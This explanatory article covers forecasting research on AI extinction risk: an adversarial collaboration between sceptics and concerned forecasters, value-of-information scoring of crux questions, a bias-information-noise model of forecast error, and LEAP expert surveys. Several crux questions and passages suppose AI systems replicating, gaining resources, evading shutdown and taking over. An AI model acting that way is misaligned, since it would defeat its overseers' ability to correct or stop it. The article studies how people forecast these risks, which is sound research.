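Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had reacted to AI, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

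Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the organisers asked both groups for each side's best arguments, their answers largely matched. Both said, for example, that the sceptics' case relies on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everyone. This is only moderate evidence, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without fully understanding it.

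### Scoring a crux

The participants then looked for cruxes, which here meant questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, they gave the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used those figures to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

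A question's value of information is the amount of uncertainty that its answer should remove. One can measure this in bits of surprise. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should expect the outcome to bring an average of

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits.

Suppose this person sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would raise their estimate to 28% if this happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The same calculation gives an uncertainty of 0.86 bits in the first case and 0.63 in the second, for an average of 0.707 when weighted by the probability of each. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 0.015 bits on average, or 2% of the uncertainty, which was a high score in this project.

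| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: uncertainty removed | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
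| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

These are medians, and the groups were too small for most of the ranking to be reliable. Each participant's best question typically removed more of the uncertainty, about 5% for the concerned and 10% for the sceptics.

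Each side's highest-scoring question was whether people it trusts would change their minds. Forecasting such a change means predicting that a good reason will turn up, without saying what the reason is. One sceptic said that a change of mind among alignment researchers would matter only if their reasons were convincing.

A question can also score low because it is poorly worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all seek power and resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this scored zero, partly because some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

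### How much of the gap could close

The researchers also measured how much closer each answer would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs, the question about METR would bring them closest together. In one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it were no, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

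Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. With the researchers' compromise of 22.2%, the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35%.

Even this small gain depends on using the compromise probability. If Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes is used instead, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because people whose probabilities are consistent can't expect their own estimate to fall on average. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The question should therefore narrow the gap only if Yael has overestimated the chance of a yes.

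Twenty such questions wouldn't close the gap either, because many of the answers are related and nobody asked participants how they would react to several at once. Some answers would also increase disagreement. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that dangerous AI is coming, and others as a sign that people can control powerful AI.

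The highest-scoring questions appear to still be open in December 2026, but there is news on some of them. Paul Christiano is one of the five named alignment researchers, and the warning in Toronto of a high risk of takeover doesn't suggest a halved estimate. LEAP's superforecasters now rate AI as more important than they did in 2025, but that doesn't mean they put the chance of extinction at 5%.

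Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude in November 2026, suggests a yes on a lower-scoring question, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. The sceptics had given a yes a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Learning the answer removes only 0.29% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's. The METR question could resolve yes at any time, but a no, which would bring Blake and Yael closer together, can't be final until the end of 2030.

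### Differences about the long term

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But their median estimates of when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time and robots to lag behind software. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

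The groups came closer on a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low average well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' rows add up to more than 30% because each figure is a separate median.) The wider definition accounts for much of the convergence, and the longer period accounts for the rest. For these outcomes before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is less than five times the sceptics', compared with more than a hundred times for existential catastrophe. So the sceptics' low estimate for existential catastrophe before 2100 doesn't mean they expect AI to be harmless.

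Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it is the least tested. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests checking whether the same difference appears in debates on other subjects, and whether people who trust long arguments forecast more or less accurately.

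### Bias, missing information and noise

When forecasters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show what kind of mistake they are making. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Missing information is relevant evidence the forecaster didn't use. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

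In their example, somebody tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores below follow from this setup, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | Always 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
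| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster in the last row does worse than someone who sees nothing, but makes forecasts that look just like those of the well-informed forecaster in the second row. Telling the two apart requires comparing their forecasts with many outcomes.

For real events, the model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the signals is Z. Then

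- bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance.

Satopää and colleagues applied this method to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For forecasts made a month before the outcomes were known, removing all noise would have cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about half. Removing all bias would have cut them by roughly a quarter, as would supplying all missing information. Superforecasters scored 0.08 and untrained individuals 0.19, and about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise.

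The tournament's researchers had designed a short course in probability to remove biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, and they credited its benefit to that. The course did help people working alone, but by the model's estimate, lower noise improved their scores by 6.2% and lower bias by only 0.8%. Satopää and colleagues suspect that trained people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, but they warn that this explanation also comes from hindsight.

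Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simply averaging forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore won't correct a mistake that most forecasters share.

Noise in this model is any unexplained variation, so some of it may be a pattern nobody has noticed. Satopää and colleagues made this less likely by testing the model on simulated forecasts where they knew the right answer.

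Nobody can divide up the error in a single forecast, such as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad. The groups in the intelligence tournament each answered between 87 and 191 yes-or-no questions, and their forecasts on different questions were only weakly correlated. The XPT had only 38 resolved questions in mid-2025, many of them about amounts. Its results on AI benchmarks also shared a cause, so a single unexpected jump in AI progress would make many forecasts too low at once. This could wrongly appear in the model as a lasting bias.

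Applying the model to AI would require about 100 resolved yes-or-no questions, spread over several years and covering subjects as different as laws, accidents, prices and research. LEAP's monthly surveys could eventually supply them. The results would still describe only forecasters' average errors on questions like those, and forecasters may make different errors about extinction.

### What written reasons show

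LEAP also asks its forecasters to explain their answers, and the first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses these explanations to describe why people expect fast or slow progress. It also attributes 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

Profession explains little of the disagreement. LEAP found only small differences between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant.

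Forecasters can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's fourth LEAP survey, some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others thought that AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenue without requiring more staff.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments contributes to the disagreement. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

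Reading about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who aren't worried have less reason to read about them. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had spent 80 hours on the subject and could explain the other side's case, yet they hardly changed their minds. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain part of the disagreement among AI experts in general, but not the disagreement between well-informed people.

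### An error in the question

Sometimes the mistake is in how researchers measured an opinion. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and its paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance of being the closest match. But the experts had been asked what share of LEAP's panel would choose each scenario in 2030.

An outside reader pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. Two experts could both expect the rapid scenario to get about 23% of the panel's votes on average, yet disagree about its chance of winning a majority. One might be certain that it will get 23%, which rules out a majority, while the other sees a 46% chance that it will get just over half the votes and a 54% chance that it will get none. The reader also objected that panellists had to choose one of the three scenarios, so even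 the closest match might be a poor one.

The institute corrected its report and announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The original report had treated the 23% as the experts' probability for that scenario and contrasted it with the much bolder predictions of AI company leaders. Anyone trying to explain that contrast would have been partly explaining the report's mistake.

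### Recording reasons in advance

When forecasters record only a probability, researchers can score it but can't tell whether a correct forecaster was right for the reason they expected. For example, LEAP's median expert expects the share of new hires at leading technology companies with no more than a year's experience to stay near 7% until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019. Some panellists blame AI and others blame the wider economy. If the share stays near 7%, both groups will score equally well. But because they gave their reasons, researchers can test these explanations by checking whether hiring recovers when the economy does, and whether it stays lowest in the jobs AI does best.

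Reasons also help check a forecaster's other numbers. Flint, one of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, wrote that AI would need a major physical presence in people's lives before it could wipe out humanity. Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system could control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car, but would put the risk at 1.1% whether or not this happened. Assembling a model car may be too weak a sign to change Flint's estimate, in which case Flint could name a more convincing one now. Otherwise, robots may matter less to the estimate than Flint's written reason suggests.

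Most of the project's questions will resolve by 2030, and the institute leaves open how far people should then trust the more accurate side's forecasts about 2100. The answer depends partly on the reasons behind those forecasts. If robots develop slowly, that supports a low estimate of the risk based on slow robotics, but it lends little support to one based on confidence that governments will react in time.
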